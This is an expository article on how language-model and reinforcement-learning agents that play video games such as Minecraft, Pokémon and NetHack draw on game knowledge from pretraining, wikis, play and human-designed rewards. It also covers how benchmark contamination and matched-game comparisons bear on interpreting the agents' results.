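# Language-model agents in video games and the game knowledge they bring from the internet

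## Where a game-playing agent can get its knowledge

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text by training on very large amounts of it. A language-model agent combines such a model with software that lets it carry out a task. In a video game, for example, the software repeatedly sends the model the state of the game, and the model chooses the next action. Games are convenient tests for these agents because they are cheap and reproducible, and people have already set scores to compare with (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, *SpeedrunBench*, 2026).

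Popular games are awkward tests for language-model agents because much of what players have written about them is in the text from which the models learn. This writing spans decades and includes fan wikis, walkthroughs and the forums of speedrunners (people who race to finish a game in the shortest time). An agent may therefore start a game having already learned the map, the plot and the answers to the puzzles. If it plays well, the result alone doesn't show how much of the success comes from memory. An older kind of agent starts with no text at all, so it has none of this knowledge in advance.

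### Learning from reward

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward. Nobody tells the agent which action is correct. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels on the screen, and picks an action, such as a button press. It then receives a new observation and a reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. Learning changes this policy, so that if an action brings little reward in some situation, the agent becomes less likely to choose it there again.

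Learning from rewards is hard for two reasons. A reward may arrive long after the action that earned it. The agent also has to keep trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict, which leaves less time for actions that already work.

In tabula-rasa reinforcement learning, an agent begins with random behaviour and learns without human text or demonstrations. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this lack of prior knowledge slows learning. Forty people finished a simple platform game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the game so that its ladders, enemies and platforms no longer looked familiar, forty other people needed two minutes and 6,500 presses. A reinforcement-learning agent needed about 4 million presses for either version, because it started with no knowledge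 of what such objects look like.

In a larger game, with 120 players for each version, the average time rose from 1.8 minutes to 20 when the researchers disguised every visual cue about objects. In the intermediate versions, misleading cues slowed players more than missing ones did. Players took 4.3 minutes when plain blocks replaced the objects, and 6.1 when the enemy looked like a coin and the spikes looked like ice cream.

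### Pretraining and the harness

A language model gets its knowledge from pretraining, the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it from the web. It can learn about games this way without anyone intending it to. For example, if a wiki sentence says which item opens which gate, a model that predicts the sentence well has in some form stored the fact. Below, "recalled knowledge" means facts about a game that the model holds from training before play begins.

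The model by itself only turns text (or text and images) into more text. The software around it, the harness, supplies observations, memory, maps and tools, and carries out the actions. *DiG-bench* (2026), a test of discovery in games, includes about the simplest harness possible. The harness sends the task and the opening state, and the model answers with exactly one legal action. The harness then applies that action and adds the new state to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the game ends. Richer harnesses do more between calls. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) defines a harness more generally as software that calls a fixed model repeatedly, keeps state and chooses later queries based on earlier answers.

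The harness can make a large difference to an agent's score. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) defines the policy of a language-model agent as π_{θ,η}(a | h), the probability of action *a* given the history *h*, which depends on both the model's parameters θ and the harness η. In its tests on Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when it received the game as a grid of text symbols, 3.7% when it received pixels, and 0.3% when it received the game's own text description. With the symbol grid and the model's longest reasoning setting, a harness that kept a compact memory and supplied guidance for each floor reached 15.8%, against about 11% for a plain one. These are averages over five episodes, so the smaller gaps should be treated with caution. The model had the same pretraining throughout, so whatever it remembered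 about Craftax was also present when it scored 0.3%.

### Four sources of knowledge

Unlike other game-playing agents, language-model agents can recall game knowledge from pretraining. GPT-5 can name the drink that gets a player past the guards of Saffron City in Pokémon Red. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls this step relatively arbitrary, and human players have to discover it. Knowledge this detailed, or wiki-level knowledge, includes facts (recipes, item effects, the events that open a gate), routes through the map, strategies, and glitches, which are programming errors that players can use to gain something the developers did not intend.

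An agent cannot use all kinds of game knowledge equally well. A fact is useful as soon as the agent can act on it. A route helps only if the agent can tell where it is, and an agent following a strategy still has to judge its current situation. Some glitches require pressing a button within a particular frame, and reading about them doesn't guarantee that the agent can do this. Wiki-level knowledge also keeps growing. Fujinuma and colleagues mention a glitch in Super Mario Bros. that a speedrunner found 40 years after the game's release.

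Text looked up or supplied during play can produce behaviour that looks just like recall. In *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*, Downing (2026) reports that OpenAI's model cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It played from the server's network traffic and database files with quest data, not from the screen. An agent that walks straight to the right character may have just read the location. Other media can have the same effect. *ASH*, an agent that plays Pokémon Emerald, finds relevant internet videos when it gets stuck and learns from them. Experimenters can take away a file or block a website much more easily than they can remove knowledge of a single game from a trained model.

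An agent can learn about a game by playing it. *PlayCraft* (2026) describes agents that test guesses about a game's rules and use what they learn in later attempts. Showing that a particular success came from such learning is harder. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) compared a single call to a language model, which had to infer how a small grid world works, with a full procedure that then refined the answer against recorded and new play. In a world called Lava, the win rate rose from 8% with the single call to 83% with the full procedure, and most of that gain can hardly be recall. In another, Block, it rose only from 49% to 60%. Eight of ten runs in Block arrived at the correct conventions, which the task description had left out, but the paper does not count this as learning because the model may have favoured those conventions from the start.

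The source of an agent's knowledge also matters when the agent writes its own tools. In one case in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of a puzzle game's six levels in 1,415 actions when it could revise only its notes, and won the whole game in 256 actions when it could also write programs that read the screen. It developed those programs through play. If a person had written them beforehand, the same score would have partly reflected that person's knowledge.

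The remaining source is knowledge that people build into rewards or tools. The harness in *Gemini 2.5* (2025), with which Google's model played Pokémon Blue, read part of the game's memory directly and gave the model some general tips. It also included a second copy of the model with special instructions for boulder puzzles, which somebody wrote because they knew the game has them. Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Continual Harness* that people kept refining the harness as the agent worked through that game and others. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) describes a system that is not a language model. It finished the game by picking from a list of choices, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it when it got stuck. Whoever writes such a list makes some of the decisions about how to play the game.

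In reinforcement learning, human knowledge usually enters through reward shaping, which means adding rewards for intermediate steps. *PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) notes that earlier agents cleared the first two gyms of Pokémon Red with heavy reward shaping and engineered observations. An agent that learns by trial and error may therefore still have had human help.

### What recall is worth: a worked example

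Suppose three learners face a game with *k* steps. Each step has *n* options, exactly one of which is right, and nothing indicates which one.

Three learners face a task with *k* steps, each with *n* options, only one of which is right. The first guesses at random and receives a reward only if all *k* choices are right. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/n^k, so it needs n^k attempts on average. The second is told after each choice whether it was right, and never repeats a wrong option. The right option is equally likely to be the first it tries, the second, or any other up to the *n*th, so it makes (n+1)/2 choices per step on average. The third remembers the answers and makes *k* choices.

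| Learner | Average needed | With n = 20 and k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses, reward only at the end | n^k attempts | 160,000 attempts |
| Hears the result of each choice | k(n+1)/2 choices | 42 choices |
| Recalls the answers | k choices | 4 choices |

The top row counts whole attempts. If each runs to the end, it comes to 640,000 choices.

Theorists call the guesser's problem the combination lock, an example that *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces back at least to Koenig and Simmons. The paper shows that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can do no better than random guessing at the start if its estimates begin at zero, because they stay at zero until the first complete success. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat that must move right *N* times in a row to reach a chest.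 Even with only two options per step, random play takes 2^N episodes on average, more than a quadrillion when *N* is 50. A learner that remembers what it finds needs at most *N* episodes, though it also starts with a map of the grid and sees after every move which way it went.

The example assumes that the right answers stay the same from one attempt to the next, and that the guesser keeps no record of failed combinations (a perfect record would only halve its average, to about 80,000 attempts). It also assumes that a mistake uses up only one choice for the learner with feedback, without sending it back to the beginning, and that the learner that recalls is correct about everything and can carry out what it remembers. Even partial recall helps a great deal, since a guesser that remembers three of the four answers needs 20 attempts on average. But an agent that remembers a wrong answer and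 never departs from it will never finish.

Real games rarely offer twenty indistinguishable options. Nearly all of Dubey and colleagues' players fetched the key before going to the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when the key and door both looked like plain blocks. General knowledge about keys reduces *n*, the number of plausible options, without any memory of the particular game. An agent can therefore do far better than random guessing without recalling a walkthrough.

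Someone also has to decide to give feedback on each step. Sometimes the game's developers have done this, as when a door visibly opens. If the game gives no sign, the person training the agent has to add the signal, which requires already knowing the right steps, perhaps from a wiki. The drop from 160,000 attempts to 42 choices then comes from human knowledge of the game, as the drop to 4 does, but here the agent gets that knowledge through the reward.

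### Contamination and the matched comparison

Contamination means that training data contains material that answers a test, so the test partly measures recall. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases, translations and discussions derived from the test as well as verbatim copies. By that standard, any walkthrough of a famous game in the training data contaminates a test that uses the game. Such material is hard to keep out. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes how new tests soon spread to repositories and forums, and from there into later training data.

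Contamination, such as knowledge from a wiki, invalidates a test only if the test is meant to show that an agent can find its way in an unfamiliar world. If the question is whether the agent can finish Pokémon Red, using that knowledge is no more objectionable than using a guidebook.

Finishing a famous game doesn't show where an agent got its knowledge. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, the model finished the puzzle game for $571 in computing charges. The run shows that the model and its harness together had what they needed to finish, but the ending would be the same whether the model remembered the solution to a room or worked it out during play.

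Quizzing a model can show that it knows about a game, but not that it used that knowledge in play. *FlashAdventure* (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet questions about particular adventure games. GPT-4o showed signs of contamination, mixed with made-up details, on three of ten questions. In one case it knew the relevant content but failed to perform the action in play. This failure to act on a fact that the model states correctly is called the knowing-doing gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no signs of contamination and played better.

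A matched comparison changes the game instead. The experimenter runs the same agent on two similar games, one that many guides describe and one that few do, and compares the results. Fujinuma and colleagues pair Super Mario Bros. and Super Mario Land with the open-source SuperTux, Pokémon with Tuxemon, and Mario Kart 64 with SuperTuxKart. Ashok and colleagues compare the official Pokémon games with ROM hacks, which are fan-made games built on official ones. Researchers have made similar comparisons with mathematics tests. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) cites work in which some models scored up to 8% higher on GSM8k, a widely circulated set of school problems, than on GSM1k, a fresh set of the same kind.

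No such pair of games is perfectly matched. SuperTux may be harder or easier than Mario, whereas Dubey and colleagues could keep the structure of their game identical and change only the pictures. Knowledge of the genre carries over to both games, so the comparison can isolate only the effect of knowledge specific to the famous one. It can also overestimate that effect, because an agent that brings a habit from the famous game into a lookalike where the habit is wrong may do worse than one with no memory of either, much like the players who met spikes that looked like ice cream.

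## Minecraft: recipes known in advance and recipes found by trial

In Minecraft, players break blocks and make things from them. Each new game generates a different world of forests, deserts, mountains and caves, so no guide can show where the nearest tree or diamond is. But the recipes and the rules about which tool breaks which block are the same in every world, and fans have written them all down. An agent that has learned from these texts may already have information about what to make and in what order, even though it starts without a map.

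Researchers have mostly tested Minecraft agents on getting a diamond, starting with an empty inventory. DreamerV3 learned to do this by trial and error. Video PreTraining learned from videos of people playing. Voyager and Ghost in the Minecraft relied on text that a language model had seen in pretraining or that the researchers had given it. All four first appeared in 2022 and 2023, and newer agents have followed.

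### From wood to diamond

A player starts by hitting a tree until a log comes loose. Logs make planks, and planks make sticks and a crafting table, where the player can build tools. A wooden pickaxe takes three planks and two sticks. It breaks stone into cobblestone, which makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore (a wooden one yields nothing), the furnace turns the ore into ingots, and the ingots make an iron pickaxe. The player needs the iron pickaxe to mine a diamond, which is found deep underground. The MineRL competitions for Minecraft agents divide this sequence into 12 milestones: log, plank, stick, crafting table, wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, stone pickaxe, furnace, iron ore, iron ingot, iron pickaxe and diamond.

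The player needs more than one of some items. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) wrote a plan by hand that requires three logs, 11 cobblestones and three pieces of iron ore. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to complete the whole chain.

An agent that acts at random has almost no chance of breaking its first log in Minecraft. Breaking a log means holding down the attack button for three seconds, so a program that picks an action 20 times a second has to pick "attack" 60 times in a row. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, put the chance at (1/2)^60, or about one in 10^18, for a player already facing a tree who attacks with probability one half at each step. The chance is far smaller with 25 equally likely actions. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version of the DreamerV3 paper published in Nature in 2025, gives it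 as (1/25)^400, or roughly 10^-560. The 400 looks too high for wood, since three seconds is only 60 steps, but 60 steps still gives about 10^-84.

After collecting a log, a player must complete the remaining steps in the right order, as with a combination lock. A player can't craft a wooden pickaxe without planks and sticks, and can lose progress by dying or dropping an item. Baker and colleagues trained an agent that started with random behaviour and used mouse and keyboard controls, rewarding it for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. It sometimes got sticks by breaking leaves, but it never learned to collect logs reliably.

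### DreamerV3: learning from scratch

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning agent that starts with random behaviour and learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the next observation (in compressed form) and the next reward after each action. The model trains on stored records of what the agent observed, did and received during play. The agent can then use the model to get a lot of practice from a short stretch of real play. Starting from a stored moment, it plays out about 15 steps predicted by the model. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward will come after those steps, and a third, the actor, shifts towards the actions with the highest estimates.

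In Minecraft, the agent received a 64 × 64 pixel image, the number of each item it held, the item in its hand, and its health, hunger and breath. It could choose from 25 actions. In each episode, it earned one point the first time it reached each of the 12 milestones. It also gained a hundredth of a point for each heart of health it recovered and lost the same amount for each heart it lost. An episode lasted up to 30 minutes, or 36,000 steps.

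The researchers trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, which is about 58 days of play at normal speed. All ten found at least one diamond. Three other reinforcement-learning algorithms found none, though some of their agents got as far as the iron pickaxe. Even at the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average score was 9.1 points, against 7.1 for the best of the other algorithms.

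Training took nine days on one graphics processor, with 64 copies of the game running at once, though Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* describes it as nine days of continuous play.

Hafner and colleagues describe DreamerV3 as learning from scratch, without human data or curricula. It did learn without demonstrations or text, but some human knowledge of the game reached it through the environment. The researchers sped up block breaking, so that a log took a few steps instead of 60. Crafting took one action, where a human player has to arrange items in a menu with the mouse. The agent had only 25 actions, including movement, so the people who chose them had already excluded nearly all of Minecraft's more than 350 recipes.

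The milestone rewards probably helped most. DreamerV3 multiplies a future reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so at the start of an episode, a diamond 20 minutes (24,000 steps) away is worth less than 10^-31 of a point, far too little to teach the agent to chop down a tree. With a point for each milestone, the next reward is usually much closer. This is a mild form of reward shaping. The agent earns a point for getting an item but isn't shown how to get it. Writing the list of milestones still required knowing the recipes.

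### Video PreTraining: learning from recordings

By imitating people, OpenAI's Video PreTraining agent progressed beyond collecting its first log. Baker and colleagues collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the web and kept 70,000 hours of clean footage. The videos didn't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers paid people to play for 1,962 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse movements. A first model learned from these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it, which is easier than predicting a player's next action from earlier frames alone. It identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

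The first model then labelled the 70,000 hours of video, and a second model learned from them to predict each action from past frames alone. The second model can play the game by carrying out the actions it predicts. Like a person, it sees only the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard, acting 20 times a second. Trained by imitation alone, it made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, while the paid players made 5.44.

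The researchers then trained the model further, first on videos of the early game and then by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute episodes, with a reward for each item. The final agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and crafted a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and time limit did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

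Two of the variants Baker and colleagues tested help explain what the videos contributed. When reinforcement learning started from the general video model, without the extra early-game videos, the agent learned everything up to the furnace but never smelted an iron ingot. They think the imitated behaviour led to smelting too rarely for the reward to reinforce it. In the other variant, they removed a penalty that kept the agent close to its imitated behaviour. The agent then got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, probably because it lost skills such as making a pickaxe before it got far enough for them to earn rewards.

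The videos made the agent likely to try the sort of thing that people do in Minecraft, often enough for it to learn from rewards. This knowledge also comes from the internet, but the agent can express it only by playing. The videos gave it no list of recipes to look up, and it cannot answer questions about how to make a furnace.

### Voyager: a language model that writes programs

Voyager is a language-model agent built on GPT-4. Its harness gives GPT-4 a text description of the situation (inventory, nearby blocks and creatures, time of day, health, position) instead of an image of the screen, and GPT-4 replies with a JavaScript program. The program controls the character through Mineflayer, a library of ready-made commands for Minecraft. Voyager receives no rewards, and GPT-4's parameters never change.

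At the start of each cycle, GPT-4 proposes a task, such as mining three pieces of iron ore. Its prompt contains an instruction to discover as many diverse things as possible and a list of the tasks the agent has completed or failed. Recalled knowledge matters most at this step, because suggesting iron once the agent has a stone pickaxe requires the knowledge that a stone pickaxe can mine it. After the agent has completed 15 tasks, an older model, GPT-3.5, adds advice by asking and answering its own questions, such as how to obtain diamond ore. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a Minecraft wiki to consult, but they call the wiki optional because the model already understands the game's mechanics well.

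GPT-4 then writes the code. It doesn't need to recall the recipe, because a function called craftItem looks it up once the program names the item. GPT-4 still has to know that iron needs smelting, which fuels burn and where to dig. One of its programs looks for deepslate, a kind of rock, only below height zero. The researchers also put some facts into the prompt, such as a comment in the sample code that iron ore is usually underground.

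When a program fails, the harness returns the error, including the name and amount of any missing ingredient, such as "I cannot make stick because I need: 2 more planks". An agent that did not know the recipe could learn it from this message. GPT-4 also tried to craft an acacia axe, an item that does not exist, and the error message led it to make a wooden axe instead.

A separate copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests a correction. The check also requires knowledge of the game, because it relies mainly on the inventory. An example in the checker's prompt explains that rotten flesh is evidence of a killed zombie, but the checker sometimes failed to treat string as evidence of a killed spider.

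After four failed attempts, the agent moves on to another task. If a program works, the agent stores it in a skill library with a short description, and later prompts include the five stored programs that best fit the new task. The library contains what Voyager has gained from play, although GPT-4 used recalled knowledge to write the programs.

In three runs of 160 prompting rounds each, Voyager made iron tools in every run, after 21 rounds on average. It made a diamond tool in one run, after 102 rounds. The agent kept its inventory when it died, so it lost much less by dying than an ordinary player would.

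### What Voyager's ablations show

Wang and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or replace one part of a system to measure how much it contributes. When they replaced GPT-4's proposed goals with random picks from a list of 101 items, Voyager found 93% fewer different items. Without the checker, it found 73% fewer. With GPT-4 writing the code, it found 5.7 times as many as with GPT-3.5. The researchers' handwritten ten-step plan for reaching a diamond also did worse than GPT-4's own goals, but the score counted different items, which put a plan that stops at one diamond at a disadvantage.

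None of these tests removes GPT-4's knowledge of Minecraft. Choosing goals at random removes the order of items that GPT-4 recalls, but it also ignores what the agent is holding and where it is. In the test with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 still chose the goals and checked the results, so the gap probably reflects programming skill more than knowledge of the game.

Wang and colleagues also rebuilt AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent program, for Minecraft. It used GPT-4, as their own agent did, so it presumably recalled the same knowledge, but it needed 135 rounds on average to make iron tools and never made a diamond one. The difference came from the harness, the program around the model.

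The researchers also put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four new tasks, such as making a compass or a diamond pickaxe, with three attempts at each. With the skill library from its earlier play, it succeeded in all 12 attempts. Without the library, it succeeded in 11, but took 26 to 36 rounds per task instead of 18 to 21. Earlier practice mainly made the agent faster, since GPT-4's knowledge, the ready-made commands and the error messages were enough for it to succeed in almost every attempt.

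GPT-4's knowledge of the game was not always correct. It sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which did not exist in the game at the time, and it tended to use cobblestone as fuel, though cobblestone does not burn.

### Ghost in the Minecraft: supplying the wiki

*Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) relied less on the model's memory. For each item, its harness looks up the recipe and the relevant passages of a Minecraft wiki. GPT-3.5, instructed to use the supplied text as well as its own knowledge, then lists the materials and tools the item requires. This procedure repeats for each material and tool until it reaches items with no requirements, producing a tree of sub-goals.

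A planner, also a language model, works through the tree with actions such as "explore", "mine", "craft" and "dig down". Scripts that the researchers wrote by hand carry out these actions and can read the distances to surrounding objects and the types of nearby blocks directly from the game. The agent saves plans that work and later condenses several of them into one for reuse.

The agent found a diamond in 67.5% of ten-minute games. It also obtained each of the 262 items that the researchers tested at least once. To see what each part contributed, they added the parts one at a time and played 40 games with each version:

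| Version | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 0% | 0% |
| With sub-goals | 2.5% | 0% |
| With feedback on each action as well | 20% | 5% |
| With the wiki and recipes as well | 57.5% | 35% |
| With saved plans as well | 95% | 67.5% |

The version with sub-goals and feedback but no wiki comes closest to testing recall, since GPT-3.5 had to supply the recipes itself. It found a diamond in 2 of 40 games, compared with 14 of 40 when it had the wiki and recipes. Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the information in the supplied text that diamonds are more common at levels 10 to 12. GPT-3.5 may not have known this, or it may have known it but not used it in its plans (the knowing-doing gap). The experiment does not show which. Saved plans then nearly doubled the success rate, and that improvement came from play.

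### Why the success rates are not comparable

| | DreamerV3 | Video PreTraining | Voyager | Ghost in the Minecraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Small image, item counts, health | Screen image | Text description | Text description |
| Controls | 25 actions, one-step crafting, faster block breaking | Mouse and keyboard | Programs that call ready-made commands | Hand-written scripts |
| Game knowledge from outside play | Milestones and action list | 70,000 hours of video, item rewards | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, facts in prompts | Wiki, recipes, GPT-3.5 |
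| Rewards | One point per milestone | Points per item | None | None |
| Experience | 100 million steps | 1.3 million episodes after the videos | Up to 160 rounds of prompting | Two days on one 32-core machine |
| Diamond result | 0.4% of episodes of up to 30 minutes | Almost 20% of ten-minute episodes | One run in three | 67.5% of ten-minute games |

Ghost in the Minecraft, DreamerV3 and Video PreTraining were not doing the same task, though Zhu and colleagues compare Ghost in the Minecraft's 67.5% with the other two agents' results and conclude that reinforcement learning is inefficient in Minecraft. Video PreTraining had to hold down a button for three seconds and drag items around a menu, while Ghost in the Minecraft called a script. DreamerV3's "100%" is the share of training runs that ever found a diamond, and at the end of training it found one in 0.4% of episodes. Wang and colleagues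 decline to compare Voyager with agents that play from pixels because Voyager does not attempt perception or fine control.

The resources these agents needed are also hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues report that their agent needed less than one ten-thousandth as many steps in the game as earlier agents, and no graphics processors for training. These figures leave out the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.5, the time fans spent on the wiki and the work of writing the scripts, all of which replace experience that the earlier agents had to collect for themselves.

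Comparisons within one paper are safer because the interface stays the same. With mouse and keyboard, reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress, but adding the videos let it reach diamonds in almost 20% of episodes. With scripts, adding the wiki raised the rate from 5% to 35%. In both cases, knowledge from other players greatly helped an agent that could already carry out the necessary actions or could learn to.

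### Agents of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. They describe it as the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from offline data, without practising in the game. It learns a world model from recorded human play, imitates the players, and then improves through reinforcement learning inside the model. DreamerV3 reached the same milestone without human recordings, but it needed 100 million steps in the real game. When Dreamer 4 plays, a sequence of prompts guides it through the intermediate tasks towards the diamond. Someone who knows the recipes chose the order of these tasks, as with DreamerV3's milestone rewards.

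Newer tests are also designed to separate knowledge of Minecraft from common sense. *MineExplorer* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work from images and text, includes a prompt for judging whether someone who had never played Minecraft could work out how to do a given task. Chopping trees, fighting a zombie and smelting iron don't require specific knowledge of the game, but building a nether portal, a gateway to another part of the game, does, because nothing in ordinary life suggests lighting a frame of obsidian with flint and steel.

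The prompt also lists mining diamond ore among the tasks that need no special knowledge. This is reasonable for the digging itself, but less so for the whole chain of steps leading to it, since a newcomer would be unlikely to guess that iron ore drops nothing when mined with a wooden pickaxe.

### ADAM: changing the recipes

A direct way to test whether an agent relies on recall is to change the game so that what it recalls is wrong. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) altered Minecraft's technology tree, which shows the items a player needs to get other items. They removed some requirements and added new ones, so the wiki no longer matched the game. They also hid the names of the actions, so their agent, ADAM, saw gatherWoodLog only as "a" and had to find out what it did.

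ADAM discovers the rules by experiment. It starts a game with every item it has encountered so far, tries one action several times, and records what it used up and what it gained. A language model uses these records to guess which items the action requires. The agent first checks that the guessed items are enough to produce the result. It then removes them one at a time and keeps an item as a requirement only if the product never appears without it.

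In one of the paper's examples, this method corrects a false belief. In the records, an action uses up a log and produces planks. The language model correctly lists a log as a requirement, but it also lists a crafting table because crafting generally needs one. That assumption is sensible but does not apply to planks. The agent gets no planks when it tries without a log, but a single attempt without a table succeeds, which is enough to remove the table from the list.

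In the ordinary game, ADAM obtained diamonds 2.2 times as fast as the best earlier agent. Its technology tree was nearly perfect, while other methods' trees were at least 30% wrong or missing. With the altered recipes, only ADAM reached diamonds. The other agents got no further than raw iron within the step limit, and ADAM reached raw iron 4.6 times as fast as the best of them.

This is a closer match than most pairings of a famous game with an obscure one, because only the rules differ, while the world, items and controls stay the same. It suggests that the other agents' success depended heavily on knowing the real recipes. But habits from the ordinary game may have exaggerated the gap, as in other matched comparisons.

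ADAM also had some help. The items kept their familiar names, so the language model could still use what it knew about logs and planks. New actions became available only when the agent had certain items, which reduced the number of things to try. ADAM began the final tasks with an empty inventory, but it could start its experiments with whatever items it needed. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) criticises this as a shortcut, since an ordinary player would have to gather those items first.

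### XENON: correcting what the model believes

Lee and colleagues' own agent, XENON, starts with a language model's answers about the ordinary game and corrects them during play. These answers can be poor even though the game is well documented. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small model, what each item requires, it left out some requirements and included items that do not exist. It often repeated the same mistakes after they told it that a plan had failed and asked it to correct itself.

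XENON therefore keeps its knowledge outside the model, in a graph that records how many of each item go into making another. Lee and colleagues score the graph by counting the items whose requirements are exactly right:

N_true(Ĝ) = Σ_v 1[R(v, Ĝ) = R(v, G*)]

Here Ĝ is the agent's graph, G* is the true one, and R(v, ·) is the list of requirements for item *v*, with quantities. The bracket is 1 if the two lists are identical and 0 otherwise, so a recipe with the right materials in the wrong amounts scores 0.

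XENON is told only whether each attempt succeeded, so it has to work out whether a failure came from the wrong materials or the wrong action. Voyager, by contrast, received error messages that named the missing ingredient. XENON has three actions for obtaining an item: mine, craft and smelt. If an action has failed for an item at least *x*₀ times more often than it has succeeded, XENON rules it out. Once it has ruled out all three, it treats the list of materials as wrong.

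In an invented example, the model believes an iron shovel requires only sticks, and *x*₀ is 2. The agent gathers sticks and tries each of the three actions twice, failing every time. It then discards the recipe and looks at items it has already made that have similar names. If one of them is an iron pickaxe, the new guess will include iron ingots as well as sticks. The agent clears its record of failed actions and tries again. When crafting works, it replaces the guess with the ingredients the recipe actually used up.

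If the new guess also fails, XENON increases the quantities and tries again. After a set number of revisions, it marks the item as possibly nonexistent and removes it from the requirements of everything that depended on it. Otherwise, an invented item like the copper sword would block every item that supposedly needed it.

Lee and colleagues tested XENON in three versions of Minecraft, including a text version in which every valid action works. They report that it learned the requirements better than earlier agents, and still did well when the model invented items and when the researchers changed the game's rules. With a model of only 7 billion parameters, it also did better on long tasks than agents that used much larger models such as GPT-4. The model still drafted the first graph from recall, and a good draft saves many failed attempts. But the graph covers only materials, quantities and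 actions, so it can't correct the model if the model is wrong about the depth at which diamonds lie.

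## NetHack: knowing the wiki without playing well

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its walls, monsters and objects with text characters. The player has to fetch the Amulet of Yendor from a dungeon of more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of turns. The program builds new levels for each game, and death normally ends the game, so a single mistake can waste many hours of play.

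The game also has hundreds of items and monsters that affect one another in ways few people would guess. For example, touching a dead cockatrice with bare hands turns the player to stone, but a player wearing gloves can pick up the body and use it to petrify other monsters. Players collect such facts on the NetHack Wiki. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) write in *BALROG* that people need years to master the game without outside guides.

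As in Minecraft, a language model can remember the rules but not the map. Some of the rules are useful only after an experiment, because NetHack shuffles the appearance of many items at the start of each game. A ruby potion may heal the player in one game and cause blindness in the next, so a player who knows from the wiki what each kind of potion does still has to work out which kind the ruby one is. Paglieri and colleagues give the example of a player who drinks a potion, finds that it paralyses, and then throws potions of the same kind at enemies.

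### AutoAscend and the NetHack Challenge

Much of the research on the game uses the NetHack Learning Environment, which Küttler and colleagues released in 2020. It sends a program the map, the game's messages and the character's statistics, and the program sends back keystrokes. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS used it in a 2021 contest called the NetHack Challenge. Some entries were neural agents, which had learned to play, and others were symbolic agents, which followed hand-written rules.

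A symbolic agent called AutoAscend won the competition, but no entry came close to winning the game itself. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the symbolic agents' median score was more than four times that of the neural agents.

AutoAscend was not trained on the wiki, but its programmers knew the game well and wrote rules for fighting, exploring, handling items and solving Sokoban, a set of boulder puzzles in a side branch of the dungeon. Because the agents in the contest started with very different amounts of human knowledge, the results don't show that rules would beat learning if both started from the same facts. However, more data alone did not enable learned agents to catch up. According to Paglieri and colleagues, even specialised neural models trained on billions of data points from the game have made very limited progress.

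A program also applies its rules every time they are relevant. If a programmer writes that the character must never eat a corpse more than 30 turns old, the program will check the age of every corpse before the character eats it. A language model may be able to explain why old corpses are dangerous, but it might still not check a corpse's age when its character is hungry.

### How BALROG measures progress

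BALROG tests language models on six games, ranging from small grid worlds that people solve in seconds to NetHack. In NetHack, the harness describes the surroundings in English and adds a map made of text characters. The model gets a list of possible actions, but no examples of good play. It sees its last 16 observations and replies with one action. If the action is invalid, the harness reports this to the model and carries out a default action.

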